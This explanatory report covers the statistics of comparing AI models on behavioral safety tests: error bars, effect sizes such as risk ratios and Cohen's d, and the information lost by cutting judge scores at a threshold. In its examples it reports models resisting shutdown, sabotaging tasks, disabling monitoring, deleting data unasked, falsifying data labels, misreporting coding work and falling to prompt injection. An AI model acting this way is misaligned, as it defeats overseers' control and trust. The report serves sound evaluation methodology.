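# Practical equivalence and effect sizes when comparing AI models on behavioral evaluations

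## What is compared when two models take the same behavioral test

A behavioral evaluation tests what an AI model tends to do, such as deceive people, flatter them or help with harm, rather than what it is able to do. Developers of large language models run these tests before a release, usually on the new model and one or more older ones. They publish the scores side by side, and often cite a lower score for a harmful behavior as evidence that the new model is safer. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls the model better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" for the more severe kinds of misaligned behavior in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A ratio of one half could come from 2,000 flags against 1,000 or from 4 against 2, and the first would be much stronger evidence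 that the models differ.

### From prompts to a score

A behavioral test uses a set of prompts, which can be questions, requests or whole simulated situations in which the behavior could appear. The model under test responds to each prompt. A judge, often another language model with written instructions, then gives each response a number called the judge score.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole sequence, starting from a researcher's description of a behavior, such as going along with a user's delusions. An AI agent works out what the behavior would look like and writes scenarios likely to bring it out. Another agent plays the user and simulates any software tools while the tested model responds. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior is present.

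The evaluator has to reduce hundreds of such scores to one figure per model, either by averaging them or by reporting the share of responses that reach a chosen cutoff, called the flagged rate. Gupta and colleagues mostly report the share scoring 7 or more. Other evaluators use different cutoffs. For example, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a measure on which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts transcripts scoring 6 or more.

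Chance affects scores at several points. Language models sample their output, so the same prompt can produce a harmless response on one run and a harmful one on the next. When Gupta and colleagues ran each scenario five times, scores were steady for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behavior, but varied widely for those in between. Judge models can also score the same transcript differently each time. When they had judges score each of 50 transcripts five times, Claude models rarely changed their scores, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human labels on 40 transcripts and agreed with them most at the two ends of the scale.

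The measured difference between two models can depend heavily on the test setup, including which model plays the user. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies that had secret instructions to behave oddly. For one of these quirks, the gap between copy and original was about 6 points when some models played the user and about 1 point when GPT-5 did. A score therefore describes a model together with its prompts, its simulated user and its judge.

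Developers put more weight on comparisons between models than on the scores themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes about 4,100 investigations per model, based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A judge model scored each investigation on several dozen behaviors. It scored nearly every behavior in every transcript, so even a conversation about personal finance got a score for harmful sexual content. Anthropic concludes that the absolute values are often hard to interpret and that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models. Such comparisons also require both models to take the same test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the company's policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the new scores with those in earlier cards.

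### An invented comparison

From here on, this report uses an invented data set as its example. An old model and a new one answer the same 200 prompts, with one response per prompt. The prompts form 40 families, each with 5 prompts made from one scenario. Gupta and colleagues built one of their test suites similarly, from ten base scenarios with five variants each. A judge scores every response for harm from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. Differences are always new minus old, so a negative number favors the new model.

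| | Old model | New model | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average judge score | 2.30 | 2.10 | −0.20 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1.75 | 1.71 | 1.6 (paired differences) |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 10 (5%) | 6 (3%) | −4 |
| Responses scoring 5 or more | 24 (12%) | 26 (13%) | +2 |

The standard deviation measures how far individual scores typically lie from their average. With averages close to 2 on a scale that starts at 1, a standard deviation of about 1.7 means that most responses score near the bottom of the scale and a minority score much higher.

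Because both models answered the same prompts, each prompt also yields a paired difference, the new model's score minus the old model's. The 200 differences have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 1.6. Differences within a family are somewhat similar, with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). At the cutoff of 7, both models scored high enough to fail on 3 prompts, only the old model did on another 7, and only the new model did on another 3.

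### Three questions about one difference

A reader of the table could be asking any of three separate questions. The first is whether the models differ at all, or whether another 200 prompts could just as easily have put the new model behind. The second is how large the difference is. The third is whether the difference is large enough to matter to whoever decides about the release.

The two questions can have different answers, mostly because whether a difference can be told from zero depends so heavily on the size of the test. Suppose the paired differences keep their standard deviation of 1.6 and the prompts are unrelated. With 20,000 prompts, an evaluator could reliably tell a difference of 0.03 points from zero, although hardly anyone would care about a difference that small on a ten-point scale. With 20 prompts, a difference of 0.6, three times the one in the example, could still easily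 be luck. Someone has to judge how much harm, on this scale, would change a decision, because no amount of data can settle whether a difference matters.

Published summaries tend to combine three separate questions: whether two models differ, by how much, and whether the difference matters. For example, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as "a slight regression" on overall misaligned behavior compared with Claude Opus 5. "Regression" means that Mythos 5.1 did worse, and "slight" gives a rough size, but readers have to guess whether a difference of that size should worry anyone.

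### Terms for describing uncertainty

Statistical reasoning about a test begins with a population of prompts, the much larger set that the evaluator could have used and wants to draw conclusions about. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an infinite, unseen "super-population". NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US standards agency, separates two quantities that a single score can estimate: performance on the fixed list of questions, and performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The second estimate is more uncertain because it also depends on which questions happened to be chosen, so two models may differ clearly on the list even when the evidence for a difference across the universe is weak. For safety, performance across the universe nearly always matters more, because deployed models receive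 prompts that were not in the test.

Test items are usually not drawn at random from a population. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1 percent chose even some of their test items at random. Some populations also favor the newer model by design. OpenAI built one set of tests for Astra around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. It used attacker models to write another set meant to defeat earlier models, and expected those models to do worse on it. A new model that was just as unsafe, but on different prompts, would look better on such a set. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, asks authors to state the population and the intended use before they interpret a difference in scores.

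The standard error measures how much an average would typically move if the evaluator drew a fresh set of prompts and ran the test again. For unrelated prompts, Miller's formula divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of scores. The old model's average has a standard error of 1.75/√200, or 0.12, and the new model's is about the same.

The standard error of the difference between the models can be calculated in two ways. An analyst who has only the two averages takes the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors and gets 0.17. An analyst who has the prompt-by-prompt scores can use the paired differences instead and gets 1.6/√200, or 0.11. The second figure is smaller because the two models tend to find the same prompts hard (their scores have a correlation of about 0.57 in the example), and pairing removes that shared variation. Anthropic's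 *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models on popular tests, so pairing usually reduces the standard error meaningfully.

More responses per prompt would also shrink the standard error, up to a point. Miller splits the variance, the square of the standard deviation, into one part due to the choice of prompts and another due to randomness in the model's responses. Repeating prompts reduces only the second part. In Miller's worked case, with right-or-wrong scores and questions of every difficulty, two responses per question cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats could cut it by more than two thirds. One response per prompt, as in the example, is not enough to estimate the two parts separately.

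A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of an estimate. For the paired difference it runs from −0.42 to +0.02, so it just includes zero. The 95 percent means that if many evaluators each drew their own prompts and computed an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (Arawjo, 2026) points out that AI companies commonly draw error bars of one standard error either way. Those bars contain the true value only about 68 percent of the time, although readers assume they almost always do.

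The p-value is the probability of observing a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two models had the same average across the population. Here the estimate is 1.77 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.08. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.08 does not mean there is an 8 percent chance that the models are equal, and a large p-value does not prove that they are. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports that the model did worse than Sol on hateful requests combining text and images, but that this regression "is not statistically significant". This result is compatible both with no real regression and with one that the test was too small to detect.

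These figures for the example are also too optimistic, because they are calculated as if the 200 prompts were independent. The prompts come in families of five, so they carry less information than 200 independent prompts would.

Bayesian statistics starts with a prior, the set of probabilities that someone assigns to each possible size of the difference before seeing the data. An evaluator who has seen a dozen releases each change this score by less than half a point might put most of the probability between −0.5 and +0.5. After seeing the data, the evaluator multiplies each probability by how well that size of difference predicts the observed scores, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These updated probabilities are the posterior. A posterior supports statements such as "there is a 90 percent probability that the new model's average is lower", which people often mistakenly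 read into a confidence interval. The posterior depends partly on the prior, though less and less as data accumulate.

### How often benchmark papers test their results

Little of this is new to statisticians, but much of it is missing from the benchmark literature. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a keyword search, screening by a language model and reading by 29 experts to find the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. Only 16.0 percent of those, or about 71 papers, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo and others cite this figure as the share that ran statistical tests, which slightly overstates that share because a paper could count with error bars alone.

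The review covers academic benchmarks, most of which test ability; only 8.1 percent concerned alignment. It leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, where many comparisons between a new model and its predecessor appear. In 2026, companies report confidence intervals for only some of these results. Anthropic gives 95 percent intervals for the averages from its behavioral audit, and OpenAI gives them for its fixed set of adversarial prompts, but the sentence about half as many flags has no interval. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 review of the available methods, also describes their adoption as uneven and says that evaluators often treat models as if they gave the same output every time.

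An announcement based on the invented data would probably leave out the averages, because a drop from 2.30 to 2.10 looks small. It would more likely report "40 percent fewer harmful responses", because the number of responses scoring 7 or more fell from 10 to 6. That percentage is correct, but it rests on a net change of four responses out of 200, and with a cutoff of 5 the new model gave two more harmful responses than the old one.

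## Ways to state how large a difference is

An effect size measures how large a difference is, rather than how sure we can be that it exists. Statisticians have defined dozens, but readers of AI evaluations will mostly see the seven below. In the formulas, M is a model's average judge score and p is its flagged rate at the cutoff of 7. The subscript 1 marks the new model and 0 marks the old one.

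| Effect size | Formula | Invented data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean difference | M₁ − M₀ | −0.20 points |
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | −2 percentage points |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 0.60 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 0.59 |
| Cohen's d | (M₁ − M₀) / pooled standard deviation | −0.12 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀ | −0.10 |
| Cliff's delta | Pr(new scores higher) − Pr(new scores lower) | needs every score |

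A developer could correctly describe the same result as "40 percent fewer harmful responses" or "an improvement of about a tenth of a standard deviation". Most readers would take the first for a big improvement and the second for almost nothing. The 40 percent comes from 16 flagged responses and the tenth from all 400 scores, but the contrast is mostly due to the choice of measure, because Cohen's h uses only the flagged rates and is also about a tenth.

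### Differences and ratios

The raw mean difference is in the judge's units, so a reader can look up what a point means in the judge's instructions. However, it treats all points as equal. The new model's average would fall by 0.20 if forty responses improved from 2 to 1, or if five improved from 9 to 1.

The risk difference subtracts one flagged rate from the other. The name comes from medicine, where the risk is the share of patients who suffer some outcome. The 95 percent interval for the risk difference, calculated from the ten prompts on which only one model failed, runs from −5.1 to +1.1 percentage points. Like the earlier interval for the averages, it treats the 200 prompts as unrelated. Medical researchers often report the inverse of the risk difference, called the "number needed to treat", which here would be 50 prompts for each flagged response avoided. *Statistical inference and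 effect measures in abstracts of randomized controlled trials, 1975–2021* warns that this inverse has unpleasant statistical properties. Here, its interval would run from one fewer flagged response per 20 prompts, through no difference, to one more per 92.

Dividing the rates gives a risk ratio of 0.60, or 40 percent fewer flagged responses. Its interval runs from 0.27 to 1.34, or from 73 percent fewer to 34 percent more, and "40 percent fewer" would sound much less impressive with that range beside it.

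The odds ratio compares odds instead of rates. The odds are flagged responses divided by unflagged ones, here 6 to 194 for the new model and 10 to 190 for the old. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio while both rates are small, but the two diverge as the rates move apart and at least one passes 10 percent. In one test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI presented models with barriers such as access-denied errors. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around them in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The risk ratio is 0.30 and the odds ratio is 0.13, so mistaking the odds ratio for the risk ratio would mean reporting an 87 percent drop in the rate instead of the actual 70 percent.

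Odds ratios do have an advantage, which is that swapping failures for successes only turns them upside down. Risk ratios can change completely.

### Absolute and relative change near zero

When a rate is close to zero, a small absolute change can be a very large relative one. For example, OpenAI has an internal test of robustness to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or other outside content to redirect an AI agent. OpenAI reports that robustness on this test rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent, a gain of 3.6 percentage points, or about 4 percent in relative terms. But the failure rate fell from 3.77 to 0.21 percent, an 18-fold reduction.

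When the sample is small, one more failure can also change a ratio of small rates substantially. OpenAI's sentence doesn't include the number of attacks or an uncertainty interval. With 1,000 attacks, there would have been about 38 and 2 failures, and one more failure by Astra would have reduced the improvement from 19-fold to 13-fold. With 100,000 attacks, one more failure would have left it at about 19-fold.

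The card contains several other comparisons for which both kinds of change can be calculated:

| What OpenAI counted | Earlier model | Astra | Difference (points) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures against prompt injection, internal test | 3.77% | 0.21% | −3.56 | 0.06 |
| Successful injection within 15 attempts, external test | 27.0% | 8.5% | −18.5 | 0.31 |
| Coding tasks with flags at severity 3 or above | 0.135% | 0.063% | −0.072 | 0.47 |
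| Coding tasks with flags at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% | −5.84 | 0.70 |

The external test, by the security company Gray Swan, shows a much larger absolute improvement than the internal one but a much smaller relative improvement. This is partly because an attacker succeeds more often with 15 attempts than with one, so the external test started from a higher attack success rate.

The last two rows come from the simulated coding tasks behind the claim of "roughly half as many flags". In 54,218 tasks each, Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above and Astra received 34. That is 53 percent fewer, with a rough interval of 30 to 69 percent fewer if every flag counts as an independent event. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for this difference, though it could plausibly explain the drop from 10 to 6 in the invented data. In absolute terms, Astra received about 7 fewer such flags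 per 10,000 tasks. Whether that is a lot depends on what the flags are for and how many tasks the model will do. OpenAI's examples of severity 3 include deleting data from cloud storage without asking and disabling monitoring systems. In a million similar tasks, Astra would receive about 720 fewer flags.

Medical researchers have argued for decades about which measure to use, and there is evidence that the choice affects decisions. According to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*, clinicians are more inclined to prescribe a drug that cuts the risk of death by 50 percent than one that cuts it from 2 percent to 1 percent, although both can describe the same drug. The reporting guideline for medical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes, along with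 the numbers analyzed, each group's result and an interval.

One reason to keep the relative figure is that it usually varies less between groups. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of an earlier CONSORT guideline, notes that relative effects tend to be more stable across groups with different baseline risks, but can lead readers to overstate an effect when the outcome is rare. The absolute benefit changes with the baseline. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) makes this point about heart and kidney drugs, where similar relative effects can give patients very different absolute benefits.

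The stability of relative effects may not fully carry over to AI models, so a ratio measured in one setup may not hold in another. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, Astra made 82 percent fewer unauthorized transactions than Sol when neither model had instructions about asking for confirmation (6.8 against 38.0 percent). With those instructions, which are the default for users, the reduction was 42 percent (4.3 against 7.4 percent).

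Few medical trials follow the advice to report both absolute and relative differences. *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* cites reviews in which only 8 to 20 percent of trials did. *Current practice in analysing and reporting binary outcome data* suggests that the rule might be too strict, since each group's rate plus one effect size may be enough. This seems right for AI evaluations, as long as the counts are reported too. The text of the Astra card says that Sol's rate of false statements about coding work exceeds Astra's "by 4x", which could mean 40 percent against 10 or 0.4 against 0.1. The card is clearer about an outside test by Apollo Research, in which Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. Readers can use those counts to calculate the rates (0.17 and 36 percent) and their intervals (roughly 0.10 to 0.27 percent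 and 27 to 46 percent).

### Standardized measures

Cohen's d divides the difference in averages by the standard deviation of individual scores, which makes results from different scales comparable. For groups of equal size, the pooled standard deviation is the square root of the average of the two variances. Here it is √[(1.75² + 1.71²)/2], or 1.73, so d is −0.20/1.73, or −0.12.

Effect sizes have standard errors like any other estimate. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a study of whether language models can control their internal representations, gives a common formula for the standard error of d: √[(n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/(2(n₁ + n₀))], where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of scores in the two groups. With 200 scores per model, the standard error is 0.10, so the interval for d runs from −0.31 to +0.08. The formula assumes separate groups, so the interval is wider than necessary when both models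 answered the same prompts.

Several calculations are called Cohen's d. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, distinguishes d_s, which divides the mean difference by the pooled standard deviation, from d_z, which divides it by the standard deviation of the paired differences. In the example, d_z is −0.20/1.6, or −0.125, which is close to d_s only because the correlation between the models' scores happens to be 0.57. At a correlation of 0.9, the paired differences would vary much less and d_z would be about −0.26, with no change in either model's average or spread. Anyone reporting d therefore has to say which standard deviation they used.

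Cohen's h plays a similar role for rates. It uses an arcsine transformation to stretch the scale near 0 and 100 percent, where rates vary less by chance. A fall from 5 to 3 percent gives an h of −0.10, while a fall from 50 to 48 percent gives −0.04. This makes h useful for planning how many prompts a test needs, but few people can picture what a given value means.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, report h beside percentage points. They measured how often six models avoided forbidden tool calls, such as querying patient records, under three different system prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate ranged from 74 to 95 percent and DeepSeek V3.2's from 21 to 50 percent. These differences of 21 and 29 points both have an h of 0.62. The paper also gives the rates, with exact intervals, so readers can see that Claude's failure rate varied fivefold while DeepSeek's varied by a factor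 of 1.6.

Cliff's delta uses only the order of the scores. It compares every response from one model with every response from the other, which makes 40,000 pairs in the example. If the new model scored higher in 11,000 pairs, lower in 13,000 and the same in 16,000, delta would be −2,000/40,000, or −0.05. An evaluator needs the full scores to calculate the real value, because the averages and flagged rates in the table don't determine it. A related measure, the probability of superiority, is the chance that a randomly chosen response from one model scores higher than one from the other.

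*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, prefers delta to an ordinary d because its data are skewed and full of zeros. Harm scores are often skewed and full of zeros too. However, delta does not reflect how far apart two scores are, which is a serious weakness for safety. If the new model's six flagged responses all worsened from a score of 7 to 10, its average would rise by 0.09, nearly half of the observed improvement, but delta would change by at most 0.003.

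### The denominator trap

A standardized measure can be huge because the difference is large or because the standard deviation it is divided by is tiny. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared how accurately language models solved puzzles by reasoning alone and with a solver program. They ran each test three times and reported a d above 30 for every model. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 28.3 percent without the solver and 89.7 percent with it, with standard deviations across runs of 1.8 and 1.2 points. Dividing the 61.4-point difference by the pooled standard deviation of 1.53 gives a d of 40.

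That denominator measures how closely three averages agreed, each taken over many puzzles, so it hardly reflects how much results vary from puzzle to puzzle. The runs agreed closely because the models' sampling temperature was zero, which removes most randomness from their answers. If each puzzle counts as one observation, right or wrong, the pooled standard deviation is about 38 points and d is 1.6. The solver's effect is still very large, and a reader could compare this d with those from other studies. Guo and colleagues warn against reading their d as a conventional effect size.

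*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a d of 10.98 for a small Llama model whose accuracy rose from 0.525 to 0.866 when its prompt included worked examples. Without the examples, the model failed in nearly the same way every time, so there was almost no variation to divide the difference by.

The same thing could easily happen with a behavioral test. Suppose an evaluator ran the invented test three times and got averages of 2.29, 2.30 and 2.31 for the old model, and 2.09, 2.10 and 2.11 for the new one. Each model's standard deviation across runs would be 0.01, so a drop of 0.20 points on a ten-point scale would give a d of −20.

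### Small, medium and large

The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Mitra (2026) lists these labels in *Spark-LLM-Eval* as the convention for comparing language models, and Cartagena and Teixeira apply the medium and large thresholds to their values of h.

Cohen called his thresholds arbitrary (*Improving statistical reporting in psychology*) and advised using them only when there is no better basis (*Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude*). Researchers also disagree on the cutoffs for Cliff's delta. *The Dice Roll Method* counts 0.474 and above as large, while *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026), a study of copyright infringement, counts everything from 0.2 up to 0.5 as small, so a delta of 0.48 would be large in the first paper and small in the second.

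More importantly, the labels don't account for harm. A d of −0.12 would get the same label for flattery as for help with building weapons. Lakens gives the example of a program that reliably reduces suicides and is obviously worth having, although its d of 0.1 is below the threshold for small. In the Astra results, the 18-fold fall in prompt-injection failures has an h of −0.30, which is small by the usual cutoffs. The halving of severe flags has an h of −0.02, a tenth of the cutoff for small. How often the situation arises also matters, because a slight change in something a model does constantly can add up to more harm than a large change in something it rarely does.

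### Which measures to report together

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, recommends starting with the effect in natural units, adding the relative effect where it helps, and stating the conditions under which the result holds. That order works well for behavioral evaluations. For the invented data, a good report would state that the average judge score fell from 2.30 to 2.10, a difference of −0.20 points (95 percent interval −0.42 to +0.02). It would add that responses scoring 7 or more fell from 10 of 200 to 6 of 200, a difference of −2 percentage points (−5.1 to +1.1) and a risk ratio of 0.60 (0.27 to 1.34). It would also name the judge, cutoff and model settings, and state that these intervals do not account for the prompt families.

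Cohen's d is worth adding for comparing results across different scales, provided the evaluator states which standard deviation they used. The odds ratio and Cohen's h are mainly useful to statisticians and can go in an appendix. The best option is to publish both models' scores for every prompt, so that anyone can calculate Cliff's delta, try a different cutoff or check whether a few very bad responses account for the difference.

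## What is lost when graded scores are cut into safe and unsafe

A flagged rate is the share of responses that score at or above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 7, a response scoring 6 counts as safe and one scoring 7 as harmful, and the rate is the same whether the safe responses scored 1 or 6. Statisticians call splitting scores this way dichotomizing and have warned against it for decades. Evaluators of AI models do it routinely, partly because "3 percent of responses were harmful" is easier to understand than an average score of 2.10.

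### Bloom and its cutoff of 7

Bloom, the open-source tool that Anthropic released in December 2025, uses a judge that grades every transcript from 1 to 10, but its published comparisons use the share of transcripts that score 7 or more. Gupta and colleagues call this flagged rate the elicitation rate.

They used it to compare 16 models on four behaviors: encouraging a user's delusions, carrying out hidden sabotage under instructions, resisting shutdown, and favoring themselves when they should judge neutrally. For each model and behavior, they generated three suites of 100 transcripts, with Claude Opus 4.1 running all four stages. The rates covered almost the whole range. In Anthropic's published chart, Claude Opus 4.5's rates were 0 percent for delusions and sabotage, 10 percent for resisting shutdown, and 43 percent for favoring itself. DeepSeek V3's rates ran from 70 to 91 percent. Kimi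 K2 Thinking encouraged delusions in only 2 percent of transcripts, but its other rates were between 42 and 74 percent.

A cutoff loses little information when the differences between models are large. Gemini 2.5 Pro resisted shutdown in 87 percent of transcripts and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 7 percent, and a cutoff of 6 or 8 would probably show a big gap too. The rate is less useful when it is near zero, because a model that scored 1 on every transcript and one that scored 6 on every transcript would both have a rate of zero. Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are all at or near zero for delusions and sabotage, so their rates can't show which of them came closest to misbehaving.

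Bloom can also report the average score. Gupta and colleagues use the elicitation rate to count severe cases. Because they rely on cutoffs, they care more about the judge's accuracy at the two ends of the scale than across the whole scale. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with human labels most consistently for scores of 1 to 3 and 7 to 10. If nobody can reliably say whether a transcript deserves a 4 or a 6, it makes some sense not to rely on that distinction.

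### How much information a cutoff discards

We can calculate the loss exactly in an idealized case where scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and the new model shifts the whole distribution by a small amount δ. The average score moves by δ, and its standard error with n prompts is σ/√n. The flagged rate p, which is the share of scores above the cutoff, moves by δφ(z)/σ, where z is the cutoff's distance from the mean in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. Its standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n].

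A change is easier to detect when it is large relative to its standard error. The number of prompts needed depends on the square of that ratio, so the efficiency of the flagged rate relative to the average score is φ(z)²/[p(1 − p)].

| Share above the cutoff | Relative efficiency | Data needed to match the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 1.6 times |
| 12% | 38% | 2.6 times |
| 5% | 22% | 4.5 times |
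| 1% | 7% | 14 times |

In this idealized case, a flagged rate of 5 percent from 200 prompts is about as informative as the average graded score from 45 prompts. More information is lost as models get safer, because fewer responses reach a fixed cutoff.

The formula comes from *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983), which derived it for correlations. In one example, a researcher who cuts a variable at its mean needs 80 cases to have the same chance of detecting a medium-sized correlation as a researcher who keeps the graded scores has with 50. Cutting one standard deviation from the mean is like discarding about 55 percent of the cases.

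Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, brought the argument to medical research. They focused mainly on variables that doctors use to predict an outcome, such as age, rather than on the outcome itself. They give an efficiency of 65 percent for a normally distributed predictor cut at its median, which is Cohen's result apart from rounding. For an exponentially distributed one, which is heavily skewed, they give 48 percent.

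*The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (2026), a blog post, describes an analysis of 21,435 randomized medical trials, two thirds of which had yes-or-no outcomes. Those trials had larger samples on average than trials with numerical outcomes, but they had larger standard errors and fewer significant results. The two groups of trials studied different questions, so the use of yes-or-no outcomes may not explain the whole difference. But many of those outcomes came from cutting a numerical one, and in those cases the loss of information was avoidable.

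Harm scores are far from normally distributed, so the 4.5 in the table is only a guide. In the invented data, the difference in averages is 1.77 standard errors from zero and the difference in flagged rates is 1.26. If the observed difference held up, an evaluator using the flagged rate would need about twice as many prompts for equally strong evidence. Cohen acknowledged that a cutoff can strengthen a correlation when data are extremely skewed, but considered such data uncommon in the behavioral sciences. Such data are common in safety tests, where most responses get the lowest score.

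### Different cutoffs give different results

Many sets of scores could produce the two invented models' averages and flagged rates. This table gives the full set used in the example, as the number of responses that reach each possible cutoff.

| Score at least | Old model | New model | New minus old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 89 | −31 |
| 3 | 52 | 46 | −6 |
| 4 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| 5 | 24 | 26 | +2 |
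| 6 | 14 | 21 | +7 |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The new model looks better than the old one at a cutoff of 7 and worse at 5. At a cutoff of 6, which Anthropic has used for one of its measures, it has 50 percent more flagged responses. Chance could explain any of these three differences, but a developer who checked all three cutoffs and published the result for only one could choose which model came out ahead.

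This problem is well known in medicine. Royston and colleagues cite a review of breast cancer studies that found 19 different cutoffs for a single measure of tumor growth. They also warn against trying many cutoffs and keeping the one with the lowest p-value. When there is no real effect, this produces a false positive about 25 to 50 percent of the time, instead of the nominal 5 percent. It also exaggerates the size of the difference.

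How much the cutoff matters depends on how the judge's scores are distributed. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had several judges score 1,040 responses from two Llama models under the same kind of attack. One judge used a scale from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successful attacks gave a success rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only 5s, as some published studies do, gave 1.3 percent. The labels from the stricter cutoff also agreed less with a human annotator's labels. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10 and gave mostly 0s and 10s, so its success rate stayed between 5.6 and 6.2 percent at every cutoff tried.

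Rankings of many models tend to change less than the rates themselves when the cutoffs change. *Perception or Prejudice* (2026), a study of how 27 AI models judge personality, recalculated its main ranking under 27 combinations of cutoffs. The rank correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.925. The top places changed only when the judge's score had to reach 8 out of 10, which left even the best model with a rate of about 4.7 percent. This is less reassuring for a developer comparing a new model with its immediate predecessor, because two similar models can swap places without much effect on a correlation across 27 models.

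### The cliff between 6 and 7

A cutoff puts nearly identical responses in opposite categories. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) makes this point about patients just above and just below a medical threshold. In the invented data, 15 of the new model's responses scored 6, just below the cutoff, compared with 4 of the old model's. If the judge had been slightly harsher and given each of them a 7, the number of flagged responses would have risen from 10 to 14 for the old model and from 6 to 21 for the new one.

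Judges often change slightly because evaluators switch to newer judge models and reword their instructions. Scenarios with middling scores also vary the most between runs, so responses near the cutoff are especially likely to cross it in another run.

Responses on the same side of the cutoff all count the same, however far apart their scores are. Six of the old model's responses scored 8 or 9, and none of the new model's scored above 7. That might be the most encouraging result in the data set, but the flagged rate counts a 9 the same as a 7.

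### Movement that never reaches the cutoff

Scores can also change a great deal without affecting the rate. Suppose a developer's models scored 2, 4 and 6 on the same prompt in three successive releases. With a cutoff of 7, all three would count as safe, and the rate would not change until the fourth release, when the behavior might already be severe.

Pass-or-fail verdicts miss changes in quality that don't move a score across the cutoff. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) studied this problem in judges whose verdicts serve as training rewards. Using a judge with seven criteria and answers to mathematics and science questions, Cole constructed 14 changes that moved every score away from the cutoff in proportion to its distance, so that good responses became better and bad ones worse. None of these changes altered a pass-or-fail verdict, but all 14 were detectable when the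 judge could also give a middle grade.

A third grade helps because it adds a second cutoff, and stretching the scores changes how many fall between the two. Movement within a single grade stays hidden. Cole also warns that flattery can raise a judge's scores in a way that is indistinguishable from real improvement, and a finer scale would not fix this. The statistical model approximately fit the mathematics and science answers but did not fit a set of medical conversations, so the exact result may not hold for behavioral tests. The recommendation to use at least three grades still seems sensible because it takes almost no extra effort.

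### When a cutoff is justified

The best argument for a cutoff is that only severe responses may matter. In the invented data, the new model's 200 scores add up to 40 points less than the old model's, which makes its average 0.20 lower. Each response adds one point to the total for every cutoff it reaches, so the last column of the table above breaks down the 40 points by cutoff. A net 31 of them came from responses scoring 1 instead of 2. If a 2 means a harmless answer with a slightly odd tone, most of the improvement in the average has nothing to do with safety.

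An average can also hide a serious deterioration. If 90 responses improved from 2 to 1 and 10 worsened from 1 to 10, the average would stay the same, but the flagged rate would show the problem. The efficiency formula does not account for this because it assumes that the whole distribution shifts together, so that small changes near the average are a good guide to changes among the worst responses. That assumption may be badly wrong when comparing two AI models.

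Researchers in psychiatry made a similar argument for cutting symptom scales near the top, which was meant to count only clear-cut cases. Cohen replied that such scales almost always have a straight-line relationship with other measures, so the cut only loses information. Harm from AI models is less likely to rise in a straight line with the score. A judge might give a 4 to vague hints about making a weapon and an 8 to working instructions, and the instructions could easily do more than twice as much damage.

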